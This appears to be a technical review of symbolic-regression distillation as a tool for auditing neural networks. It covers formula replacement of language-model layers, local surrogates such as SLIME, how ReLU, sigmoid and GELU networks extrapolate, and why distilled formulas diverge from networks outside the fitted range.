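The components of a language model have far more variables and no known law to recover. Tan and colleagues replaced parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, mainly to make it run faster. Each of its 28 layers contains a feed-forward block that takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. Tan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They then used PySR to fit a formula to each of the 8 compressed outputs on 6,000 samples.

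They judged the result by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Lower is better, and the original model scored 10.79 on the test text. For comparison, they ran the model with the original block kept between the compressed input and output, and with the block removed. They replaced the layers in order, starting with the one whose replacement alone did the least damage. The table gives the rise in perplexity.

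| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

For a single layer, the formulas reduce performance by almost the same amount as compression alone, and Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from reducing the dimensions and little from the formulas. In the same row, removing the block reduces performance by 0.565 and replacing it with formulas reduces it by 0.444, so by this measure the formulas preserve only about a fifth of what the block contributes. A small drop here mostly means that the model hardly needed the block.

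The conclusion about compression holds for most individual layers. From layer 2 to layer 26, the increases in perplexity with and without formulas differ by less than 0.07, except at layer 13, where the increase is 0.21 smaller with formulas. At layer 1, however, compression raises perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raise it by 1,982. SymTorch allows reciprocals and exponentials by default, and a formula containing either may have produced enormous values on a few inputs. An auditor who tested only the middle layers would have had no warning of the failure at layer 1.

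With several layers replaced, the formulas raise perplexity less than compression alone does, and much less at ten layers. If they copied the compressed blocks exactly, the two increases would be equal, so the formulas must be computing something different. Perhaps they amplify errors from earlier layers less than the original blocks do. The results from choosing the 32 and 8 components also suggest that perplexity is a poor measure of fidelity. When Tan and colleagues kept more output components, they reproduced the block's output more closely, but perplexity first fell and then rose.

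Errors also build up from layer to layer. Tan and colleagues fitted each set of formulas separately, with the rest of the model intact, so when the replacements are combined, formulas in later layers receive inputs that differ from those they were fitted on. The perplexity increases from making each of the ten replacements alone add up to 4.9 on the validation text, but making all ten together raises perplexity by 19.7 on the test text.

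Even a faithful set of formulas would be hard to use in an audit, because each of the 32 variables is a weighted mixture of 1,536 activations and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The auditor would still have to work out which texts produce a given value of the variables.

### Smoothing the network before distillation

Dhar and colleagues attribute many failures of distillation to networks that are too steep and irregular for a short formula to match. They compare two versions of their penalty on steep slopes. The Jacobian penalty is λ times the average squared size of the network's slopes at the training inputs, so the network can still be steep where there are no data. The Lipschitz penalty limits how steep the network can be anywhere. It is λ times the sum of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch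 an input.

The penalties were tested on 20 tabular datasets, with 50 trials on each. Each trial compared an ordinary network with penalised ones, using whichever of eight λ values between 0.001 and 1 did best on the training set. The formulas came from gplearn, an older genetic program, which ran for ten generations with the four arithmetic operations. Their average R² on the true data was 0.053 higher with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 higher with the Lipschitz penalty than for formulas from ordinary networks.

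Every dataset showed some gain, but the gains were uneven. With the Jacobian penalty, three datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain was about 0.03. On power plant data, R² rose only from 0.9090 to 0.9105. Part of the improvement may also come from the selection of λ, since the penalised method could keep the best of eight attempts and the ordinary network apparently had one. A check with PySR on one dataset, California Housing, showed the same general pattern.

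The Jacobian penalty considerably reduces the network's own accuracy at some strengths, although Dhar and colleagues call the loss small. In house-price prediction on California Housing, R² fell from 0.771 for the ordinary network to 0.628 with the penalty at λ = 0.1 and 0.425 at λ = 1. The average size of the slopes fell from 34.9 to 0.7 at λ = 0.1. These R² values correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 0.48 standard deviations for the ordinary network and 0.61 for the one penalised at λ = 0.1, so the two networks' predictions must differ by at least 0.13 standard deviations.

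A formula distilled from the smoothed network can miss the steep places that the penalty removed, where a small change in the input changes the original network's output most. An auditor may want to find those places. Smoothing could still help with the search for a formula. The auditor could train a smooth copy on the original network's outputs, distill the copy, and compare the formula with the original. At any input, the gap between the formula and the original is at most the gap between the formula and the copy plus the gap between the copy and the original, so a good match to the copy is not enough if the copy is poor.

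### Local formulas with SLIME

If no short formula fits the whole network, the auditor can fit one around a single input, such as one loan applicant. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of that input. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* argues that LIME's explanations become unfaithful and unstable if a variable's effect is nonlinear even near the input. Fong and Motani's SLIME (2025) replaces the linear model with a formula found by symbolic regression.

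As SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* describes, the method fits the formula to two kinds of sample. One consists of the J real data points nearest to the chosen input x*. The other consists of synthetic points drawn at random around x*, by default with half the variance of the neighbours. The network f supplies the output for every point, and the search looks for the formula g that minimises

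Σ π(zᵢ)[f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)]² + M Σ [f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ)]²,

where the first sum is over synthetic points and the second over real neighbours. The weight π(z) = exp(−‖z − x*‖²/σ²) shrinks with distance from x*: a synthetic point at distance σ counts 0.37 and one at 2σ counts 0.02. A real neighbour counts M at any distance. The package's default settings are J = 10, M = 1 and no synthetic points at all, so a user who does not change them fits a formula to ten points.

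The real neighbours keep the formula tied to inputs that occur in practice, and they can easily dominate the fit. Suppose there are eight variables, 500 synthetic points and 100 neighbours, and σ² is the variance used to draw the synthetic points. The average synthetic point then has a weight of 3⁻⁴, or about 0.012, so all 500 have a total weight of about 6, against 100 for the neighbours.

SymTorch demonstrates the method on a network that separates two interleaved spirals. The selected formula gives class 1 if x₁(0.54 + 0.049 cos x₂) exceeds 2.91, and its loss on the local sample is zero. But a constant has a loss of only 0.0006, because nearly all the sample's weight lies on one side of the boundary. The formula's own boundary is a wavy line that stays between x₁ = 4.93 and x₁ = 5.92 for all x₂, so it can follow only a short stretch of the spiral.

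### Tests on eight datasets

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on six classification and two regression datasets. They trained a network on each, chose five inputs at random and fitted both kinds of surrogate around each input. They then tested the surrogates on 500 new synthetic points from the same neighbourhood, giving nearer points more weight.

SLIME did much better on most measures. At 28 of the 30 classification inputs, its formula gave the same class as the network on at least 95% of the weighted neighbourhood. LIME did so at 18. Those 18 are probably the easier cases, since a surrogate can match a network that gives one class throughout the neighbourhood by always giving that class. However, LIME did better at four of the 30 inputs on weighted cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities.

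LIME's results on the regression datasets are so poor that they raise doubts about the comparison. Its weighted R² on California Housing ranged from −74.08 to −6.64. A linear model fitted by least squares to the same local points should score about zero at worst, because it can always predict their average. Tan and colleagues ran the LIME library at its default settings, which draw samples from across the training set instead of the small neighbourhood used for SLIME. Much of SLIME's lead may therefore come from fitting and testing on the same region, and the test does not show how much a formula gains over a linear model fitted to that region.

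SLIME's own scores on California Housing are a better guide to its fidelity. The weighted R² values at the five inputs were −0.18, −0.17, −0.07, 0.21 and 0.81, so at three of them the formula did worse than a constant equal to the network's average output in the neighbourhood. On the other regression dataset, concrete strength, the values ran from −0.74 to 0.81. The formulas for concrete strength were still close in absolute terms, with average errors of 0.13 to 0.26 standard deviations of the target, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 for house prices.

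The difference between the two kinds of sample may explain part of this. If the real neighbours dominate the fit, the formula mainly matches the network on combinations of variables that occur in the data. The test points vary each variable independently, so they include combinations that do not occur in the data, such as a district with many rooms per household and hardly any bedrooms. A formula could therefore match the network well on real districts but poorly on the test points.

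Even the weak formulas can suggest a relationship to check. All five California formulas contain the reciprocal of x₅, the average number of people per household. For ordinary values of the other variables, all five give a lower price as x₅ rises. But they aren't good enough to estimate the size of the effect at the three inputs where they did worse than a constant.

A formula can match the network at the chosen input and fail around it, as two classification cases show. For one person in the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the formula's probabilities at the input were close to the network's, with a KL divergence of 0.04 (zero would be a perfect match). In the neighbourhood of that input, the formula gave the same class as the network only 32% of the time. Its weighted cross-entropy was 15.94, compared with 1.17 for LIME. The formula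 is a reciprocal, and with the constants as printed its denominator is 0.24 when all its variables are zero, so a modest change in one variable can take the denominator through zero, where the formula diverges. For one applicant in the German Credit dataset, the KL divergence at the input was 0.00 to two decimals, but the formula and the network agreed on the class only 5% of the time around it. The formula's probabilities there were off by only about 0.2 on average, which suggests that the network's probabilities were close to one half and the formula's were mostly on the other side of it.

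## What neural networks do outside their training range

Training data do not constrain a network's outputs far outside the training range, so those outputs depend on the network's architecture and on the weights that training happened to reach. The most important part of the architecture is the activation function, which each unit applies to a weighted sum of its inputs.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

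One of the most common activation functions is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a number z into max(0, z). A network with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

Each unit contributes zero on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and a straight line on the other, so the output is piecewise linear with at most one bend per unit. To the right of all the bends, only the units with positive wᵢ are active, and the slope is constant at the sum of their aᵢwᵢ. To the left of them, the slope is constant at the same sum over the units with negative wᵢ.

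Training can move the available bends but cannot add to them. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks of twelve ReLU units to x² from 5, 10, 25 and 150 data points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing them better.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* why deeper networks with many inputs also eventually become linear along any ray from the origin. As long as the same units stay active, every layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a. The possible combinations of active units divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. A ray cannot re-enter a convex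 region after leaving it, so it crosses a finite number of boundaries and ends in an unbounded region where one linear formula applies.

This argument does not determine the slope of the outermost pieces. Hong and Kratsios (2024) prove in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* that for any finite set of training points with one input, some ReLU network passes through all of them and is constant beyond the first and last. Another network could fit the same points equally well and climb steeply outside them, so the slope an auditor finds there depends on training.

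### The theorem of Xu and colleagues

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analyses how networks trained by gradient descent continue outside their training range. Its main theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Such a network behaves like a kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to each training input.

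Let v be any direction from the origin, t the distance travelled along it and h a further step. The theorem states that, for every h > 0,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h as t → ∞,

where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of the order of 1/ε, so halving the tolerance roughly doubles the distance needed.

Xu and colleagues tested finite networks of various depths and widths by fitting straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, and R² was always above 0.99. The networks became almost linear as soon as the inputs left that range. Counting linear regions could not have shown this, because the count doesn't determine how far out the last bend lies.

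A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate a function correctly only if the function is nearly linear along every direction from the origin. The networks failed on quadratic functions and on sums of cosines or square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of the variables' absolute values, which bends where a variable is zero but is linear along every direction from the origin.

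The theorem guarantees a straight line but not the correct one, even when the target is linear. A second theorem shows that the network approaches a linear target as the data grow if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some variables took only positive values or one variable never changed. Ordinary data preparation can leave some directions uncovered. If an analyst rescales two variables to run from 0 to 1, as in the cardiovascular example, three quarters of the directions from the origin contain no data. Centring the variables on zero would usually fix this.

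### Three networks trained on x²

Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on x² over the range from −3 to 3. Each had one hidden layer of 64 units, and only the activation function differed. All three fit the parabola almost exactly inside the range but diverged from it immediately outside.

The ReLU network continues at the slope it has at the edge of its training range. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so the continuation is roughly the tangent, 6x − 9. The tangent is below the parabola by (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. A formula that recovered x² exactly would therefore differ from the network's output by about the same amounts.

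A sigmoid unit computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so a network of such units must level off too. On the far right, its output approaches c plus the sum of the output weights aᵢ of the units with positive wᵢ. On the far left, it approaches c plus the sum for the other units. The trained network's output was still rising at the edges of the range, where x² equals 9, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other as the units saturated. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that one-input networks with sigmoid or tanh units approach a constant exponentially fast on each side, whatever their depth. But the speed depends on the trained weights, so the plateau may begin well outside the data.

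*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares networks trained on two years of ground settlement and used to predict year 10. All fit the training data to within about 2 to 3 mm. The sigmoid and tanh networks predicted 60 to 61 mm, which was 39% too low, because their outputs had nearly stopped rising. The ReLU network predicted too much settlement, and its output kept rising in a straight line.

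The third activation function, GELU, is common in transformers. It computes zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A single unit grows linearly as z becomes large and positive, and approaches zero as z becomes large and negative. It is tempting to conclude that a GELU network grows on one side and flattens on the other. But z is wᵢx + bᵢ, and a unit with negative wᵢ grows on the left instead. Two opposite units are enough to show the effect:

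GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1).

The bracket approaches 1 for large positive x and −1 for large negative x, so the sum behaves like |x| and grows in both directions.

In the trained network, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Their contributions summed to a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the target is 40,000 at both points. Of 15 networks with different widths and random seeds, 14 had outputs that grew on both sides. The other network had only positive input weights, and its output flattened on the left.

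### Drift towards a constant

When networks have thousands of inputs, their predictions often approach a constant as those inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this tendency in image and text models. The constant is close to the best prediction available to a model that ignores its input. With squared error, this is the average training target, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data.

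"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" tested convolutional networks and transformers across eight datasets and three loss functions. It measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a separate small model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the small model could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data.

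Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the weights. The later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, and training inputs lie mostly along them. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer and the output comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds. When they removed the input's signal and computed the output using only the biases from a late layer onwards, the result closely matched the best constant.

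The pattern has exceptions. Inputs deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces had the same effect on a model that predicts age, and the predicted ages rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They say they do not yet know exactly when the drift toward the constant occurs.

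### When to expect growth and when to expect a constant

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training range. Xu and colleagues study inputs that grow without limit along a ray. Pixel values are bounded, so an unfamiliar image differs more in pattern than in magnitude. The mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of length at most 1.

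The number of inputs also affects extrapolation. According to *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), the kernel of a very wide ReLU network with very many inputs is nearly constant until the inputs become large. A network's outputs could therefore be almost constant at moderate distances and still grow further out. Formula surrogates work best with few variables, so an auditor using them on a regression network with ReLU or GELU units and no normalisation should expect growth.

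Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 100 has no effect on the result. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded for every input and any training data. Without it, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. They also show that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because weights that fit the data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs even with normalisation.

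In tests on real proteins, networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural measure for larger ones. R² was 0.50 with normalisation and 0.31 without, although the scores on small proteins were almost the same. A bounded output can still be wrong, and the paper notes that continuing a linear trend would be better for some data.

Normalisation does not seem to cause the drift to a constant. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither. Normalisation does, however, affect audits of single components. Rocha and colleagues point out that a component with normalised inputs never receives values far outside its training range, however extreme the input to the whole network.

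Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which converts a score for each class into probabilities that add up to 1. Rocha and colleagues give this bound on the output as one reason why some networks converge. But a bounded output need not approach the class shares. Hein and colleagues prove that along almost every ray from the origin, a ReLU classifier's probability for some class approaches 1, provided that no two classes' scores have identical slopes in the outer regions. For example, if one of two scores gains 0.1 on the other per unit of distance, its lead after 100 units is 10 and its probability is 0.99995. The proof needs unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

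### When a network continues its target correctly

Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes zero recovers the function and extrapolates with essentially no error. They give two conditions for success. Representability means that the architecture can compute the target exactly, which limits ReLU networks to piecewise linear targets. Observability means that the training data single out the target among the functions the architecture can compute. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but data that cover only three of them do not determine where the other forty-seven are.

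Units that resemble the target can also help. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate a tanh target well if the training range is wide enough. Two-layer networks with squared units extrapolated a quadratic well, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers introduce higher powers of x.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that a good fit inside the training range reveals little about accuracy outside it. They trained a network on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 0.3% of the target's average size inside the training range and 155.9% outside it, which is worse than always predicting zero. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. It succeeded because those inputs repeat every 2π, so the test inputs matched inputs from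 the training range.

A polynomial of degree nine stays within about 1% of the sine on the training range but soon diverges from it outside. With noisy data, no method can reliably choose between two such candidates. If their root-mean-square difference is 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 100 data points, then by a bound that Aguilar and colleagues prove, no selection method can guarantee more than a 69% chance of picking the right one. The same limit applies to cross-validation within the range.

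### The wider claim about exact representation

Rocha and colleagues argue more broadly that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, so that the two agree by construction on every input. Ordinary computer arithmetic for x² meets this criterion, apart from rounding, but a piecewise linear fit to x² does not, however small its error. Their main evidence is that the same kind of network fails on x² and succeeds on |x|. They take this to rule out a general shortage of data or poor optimisation as the cause of the failure. They state that the criterion is not a theorem, and that a fitted network would refute it by agreeing exactly, under adversarially chosen shifts, with a target outside the network's representable class.

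If "generalises" means exact agreement everywhere, the claim is close to true by definition, and the proposed refutation would require something almost impossible. Inexact models can generalise to varying degrees if the word means keeping the error small enough over the range that someone cares about. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network stayed closer to x² than the other two networks did. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid networks of different depths and cut the mean squared error on a sine outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082, although no such network can follow a sine forever. The same change raised the error on a tanh target from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

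Optimisation also seems to matter more than the argument implies. With suitable weights and biases, the four-layer networks of squared units can represent a quadratic exactly, but the trained networks did not extrapolate well. Rocha and colleagues themselves report a related case, in which a network with sine units, trained on the target sin(x² + y²), had a training loss 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. But its error at unseen distances from the origin was between 1.10 and 1.31, whereas always predicting zero would have given an error below 1.

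An auditor can find out how a particular network behaves outside its training range without settling this dispute. In the GELU example, the outputs at x = 200 and x = −200 were enough to estimate the slopes of both tails.

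## Why a formula and a network diverge outside the fitted range

A formula can match a network closely on the fitted range and continue quite differently beyond it. For the ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3, a search on its outputs over that range would return x², which is short and fits closely. Beyond x = 3, the network continues roughly along the tangent, 6x − 9, so the gap is about (x − 3)².

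At x = 10, the formula gives the correct value, 100, but the network gives about 51. An auditor who took 100 as the network's output would wrongly conclude that the network extrapolates perfectly.

The same thing happens with more complicated targets. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) trained ReLU networks on data from 13 known formulas and distilled each network into a new formula. They took the new formula's form from the network but refitted its constants to the original data. On inputs between one and two times the training limits, the network had a larger error than the distilled formula in all 13 problems. In one problem, where the true formula is 0.61x₀x₁ plus a sine term, the mean squared error was 431 for the network and 0.12 for the distilled formula. The root-mean-square errors are therefore 20.8 and 0.35, so the root-mean-square difference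 between the network and the distilled formula must be at least 20.4.

### A close fit does not settle the continuation

The problem does not depend on the formula being true. Suppose a formula p(x) fits a network well on the range from −1 to 1. The fifth Chebyshev polynomial,

T₅(x) = 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x,

stays between −1 and 1 on that range but equals 362 at x = 2. So p and p + 0.01T₅ differ by at most 0.01 anywhere on the fitted range, and by 3.62 at x = 2, which is only half the range's width beyond its edge. Their mean squared difference inside the range is about 0.00005.

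Higher degrees make this much worse. At x = 2, each extra degree multiplies a Chebyshev polynomial's value by about 3.7. The table shows how much 0.01 times such a polynomial adds outside the range. Inside the range, it adds at most 0.01.

| Degree | At x = 1.1 | At x = 1.5 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.615 | 3.62 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 75.6 | 2,621 |

These are the worst cases for polynomials, because no other polynomial of the same degree that stays within the same limits on the range is larger outside it. Two polynomials of degree five or less that agree to within 0.01 across the whole range can therefore differ by at most 3.62 at x = 2. Formulas with division have no such limit. For example, adding 0.0001/(1.01 − x) changes a formula by at most 0.01 between −1 and 1, but by an unbounded amount near x = 1.01. The limit also doesn't apply to the gap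 between a polynomial and a network, because the network isn't a polynomial.

Neighbouring formulas on a Pareto front often have similar losses, and those losses do not indicate which formula extrapolates more like the network. Aguilar and colleagues showed that nobody can reliably choose between such candidates when the data are noisy. A network's outputs have no noise, so very precise comparisons could in principle separate p from p + 0.01T₅. But a short formula usually differs from the network by much more than 0.01, and the formula with the lower loss may just happen to absorb more of that error.

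A formula that fits a network more closely within the fitted range can match it less well outside that range. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026) distilled formulas from a network that classifies snapshots of atoms in a quantum simulator. Of two neighbouring formulas on the same Pareto front, the simpler matched the network's output with an R² of 0.95 on validation data and the more complex with 0.99. On artificial snapshots in which nearly all the spins point the same way, the simpler formula's R² was 0.85 and the more complex one's was 0.56.

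### Mismatched growth

Far enough out, the gap depends mainly on how fast each function grows. Suppose a network copies a formula exactly up to x = 3. It then either continues along the tangent, roughly as a ReLU network does, or stays at the value it has reached. (Real networks with sigmoid units level off later and at a different height, but the comparison works the same way.)

| Formula | Gap from the straight line at x = 10 | Gap from the constant at x = 10 | Further out |
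|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, x² | 49 | 91 | Both gaps grow quadratically |
| Exponential, eˣ | 21,866 | 22,006 | Both grow exponentially |
| Periodic, sin x | 6.2 | 0.7 | The first grows linearly, with ripples; the second oscillates and never exceeds 1.15 |
| Rational, 1/(1 + x²) | 0.33 | 0.09 | The first grows linearly; the second approaches 0.1 |
| Bounded, tanh x | 0.06 | 0.005 | The first grows linearly but slowly; the second stays near 0.005 |

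A formula can stay close to a linear tail only if it also becomes linear, with the same slope. If the slopes differ by 0.1, the gap grows by 10 for every 100 units of input. A bounded formula stays within a fixed distance of a constant tail, but that distance can be as large as the function's whole variation, as with the sine. Rocha and colleagues point out that a constant output in the middle of the usual range arouses less suspicion than one that keeps climbing. If the formula is bounded too, both outputs look plausible and the auditor has no obvious reason to compare them.

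Just outside the fitted range, the mismatch may still be small. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) tests a formula-learning method on a pendulum attached to a moving cart, whose equations contain a division that the method could not represent. The predictions were still acceptable slightly outside the training range, but further out even the best formulas differed considerably from the true values. Similarly, a search over short smooth formulas can almost never represent a trained network exactly.

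### Poles

A pole outside the fitted range has no effect on a formula's score unless it is close to the edge. At one beam energy, Cox and colleagues predicted X, which measures how often particles scatter, from a measurement F₁ of sideways flow. Their formula is

X = 9.379/(F₁ − 2.247)⁴,

with an R² of 0.98. In the simulations X runs from about 0 to 2, and the formula reaches 2 at F₁ = 0.775. At F₁ = 1.5 it gives 30, and at F₁ = 2 it gives about 2,500. Another of their formulas has X + 2.903 in a denominator, but this pole is harmless because X is a ratio of two positive quantities and can never be −2.903. An auditor therefore has to ask whether any input could come near the pole.

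Even inside the fitted range, a sample can miss a pole. The term 0.0001/(x − c) exceeds 1 in absolute value only when x is within 0.0001 of c. In a range of length 2, that is one ten-thousandth of the inputs, so a random sample of 1,000 points will usually miss it. Cox and colleagues report that some formulas fitted to normalised data developed singularities when converted back to the original units. A linear change of units can move a pole but not create one, so those formulas presumably already had poles at normalised values that nobody had checked.

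Good benchmark results do not rule out this problem. Garmaev and colleagues tested PySR and other methods on rational formulas, but they kept poles out of the region used to test extrapolation and discarded any output above 100. PySR's low errors on most of those formulas therefore give little indication of how often it returns a formula with a false pole outside the range.

Many symbolic regression programs replace ordinary division with a protected version. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses one that divides l by r as usual unless r is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, in which case it returns l. This prevents crashes but leaves nearly all of the spike near r = 0. If r is 0.00001, the result is still 100,000 times l. Anyone who reads the printed formula as ordinary division is also reading a slightly different function from the one the program evaluated.

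The analytic quotient, l/√(1 + r²), has no poles. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) adopts it, citing earlier evidence that it helps formulas predict new data and that protected division does not. However, in *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022), which reports 50 runs of each configuration, the analytic quotient generally improved the fit to the training data but not to the test data. Both papers judge formulas by accuracy, but the analytic quotient has a further advantage for fidelity because an ordinary network has no poles either.

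*Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) keeps true division but penalises unsuitable denominators during training. It applies the penalty at points from the region where the formula will extrapolate, although it has no target values there. An auditor can do better because the network supplies a target value at every one of those points. The auditor can also use interval arithmetic to check a whole region for zeros in the denominator.

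### Constants whose errors grow

A formula of the right form can still be inaccurate outside the fitted range if its constants are slightly off. If the constant in e^(1.2x) is wrong by 0.001, the value is wrong by 0.11 at x = 3 and by 8.1 at x = 6. One of Morales and Sheppard's targets contains this term, with x between −3 and 3. When they added noise equal to 1% of the target's spread, their formula had a mean squared error of 0.0068 inside the range and 11.0 outside it. An error of about 0.0017 in that constant would be enough to produce the error outside the range.

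Distillation has no noise, but the misfit between formula and network distorts the constants in a similar way. Least squares chooses the constants that best compensate for the features the formula lacks, and those constants suit only the fitted range. The resulting error grows in proportion to distance in a linear formula and faster in a polynomial or growing exponential. It fades in a decaying exponential, which soon approaches zero whether or not its constants are right.

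The error caused by slightly wrong constants also grows quickly near a pole. In tests by Garmaev and colleagues, PySR's average squared error on one rational target was 0.00005 inside the training range and 2.1 outside it. The target has a pole at x = 4.87, just beyond the test region, which ends at x = 4, so slightly wrong constants may explain much of the increase.

### Dropped variables

Symbolic regression tends to leave out variables that hardly varied in the sample. Suppose a network's output includes the term 5x₂, and x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Leaving out the term adds 0.0025 to the mean squared error, and including it takes four more nodes. If the rest of the formula has an error of 0.05, the longer formula has a PySR score of ln(0.0525/0.05)/4, or 0.012. PySR would almost certainly choose the formula without the term. If x₂ later changes by 1, the network's output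 changes by 5 and the formula's does not change.

A variable can also seem unimportant because of the values at which the auditor held the others. Morales and Sheppard give the example of

sin²(x₁/(10x₂) + π/2).

With x₂ fixed at 10, the output stays between 0.99 and 1 as x₁ moves from −10 to 10. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output falls as low as 0.29 over the same range. The method therefore varies each variable several times, with the others fixed at different random values each time.

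How much a dropped variable matters outside the range depends on how the network extrapolates. Another of their targets is 0.15e^(1.5x₀) + 0.5cos(3x₁), with both variables between −5 and 5. PySR, which they ran directly on the data, returned a formula in x₀ alone, probably because the exponential term reaches about 270 and the cosine term never exceeds 0.5. Omitting the cosine adds at most 0.5 to the formula's error against the true function, even outside the range. But a ReLU network that had learned the cosine would continue in a straight line beyond x₁ = 5, with a slope of about −1 if it kept the slope at the edge, so the gap between formula and network would grow without limit.

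Correlation between inputs has a similar effect. For one set of collisions, Cox and colleagues selected the formula X = 2.800F₁, which omits their other flow measurement, v₂. They explain that F₁ and v₂ are strongly anticorrelated in the data, so v₂ adds little once F₁ is in the formula. Omitting v₂ works only while that correlation holds. For example, if a network computes x₁ + x₂ and the two variables are nearly equal throughout the sample, 2x₁ fits almost as well. At the input (0.95, 0.05), however, the network returns 1.0 and the formula returns 1.9.

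### Unseen combinations of variables

When the sample contains no examples of two variables acting together, it cannot show how they interact in the network. Consider the case of two drugs that a laboratory has tested only singly. Three ReLU units can compute

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − max(0, x₂ − 0.5),

which is zero whenever either dose is zero. With both doses at 0.3 it equals 0.1, and with both at 0.5 it equals 0.5. A network could contain this interaction without any sign of it in the laboratory's data.

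A formula fitted to the network's outputs on those data would leave the interaction out. The term cx₁x₂ is also zero on all of them, so any value of c fits equally well, and the search would drop the term because it adds nodes without improving the fit. If an auditor concluded from the formula that there is no interaction, that conclusion would come from the preference for short formulas. Running the network on a few pairs of doses would reveal the interaction, and the auditor could then add those pairs to the fitted sample.

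Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, tried a related remedy on six datasets. They created 200 to 300 extra inputs near the sparsest tenth of the training data, used another model to label them, and ran PySR on the enlarged set. When the labelling model was a neural network, the error of the formula with the best PySR score in the sparse test regions fell by up to 50% on four datasets and rose by up to 31% on the other two. These errors are measured against the true values, so a formula that copied the network's mistakes more faithfully would look worse, even though an auditor would prefer it.

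### What compactness costs

A ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, and a short smooth formula cannot follow each one. Rocha and colleagues trained a ten-unit network on x² between −1 and 4. Its output crosses the parabola at isolated points and differs from it by up to 0.27 in between, and the formula x² would capture none of these differences.

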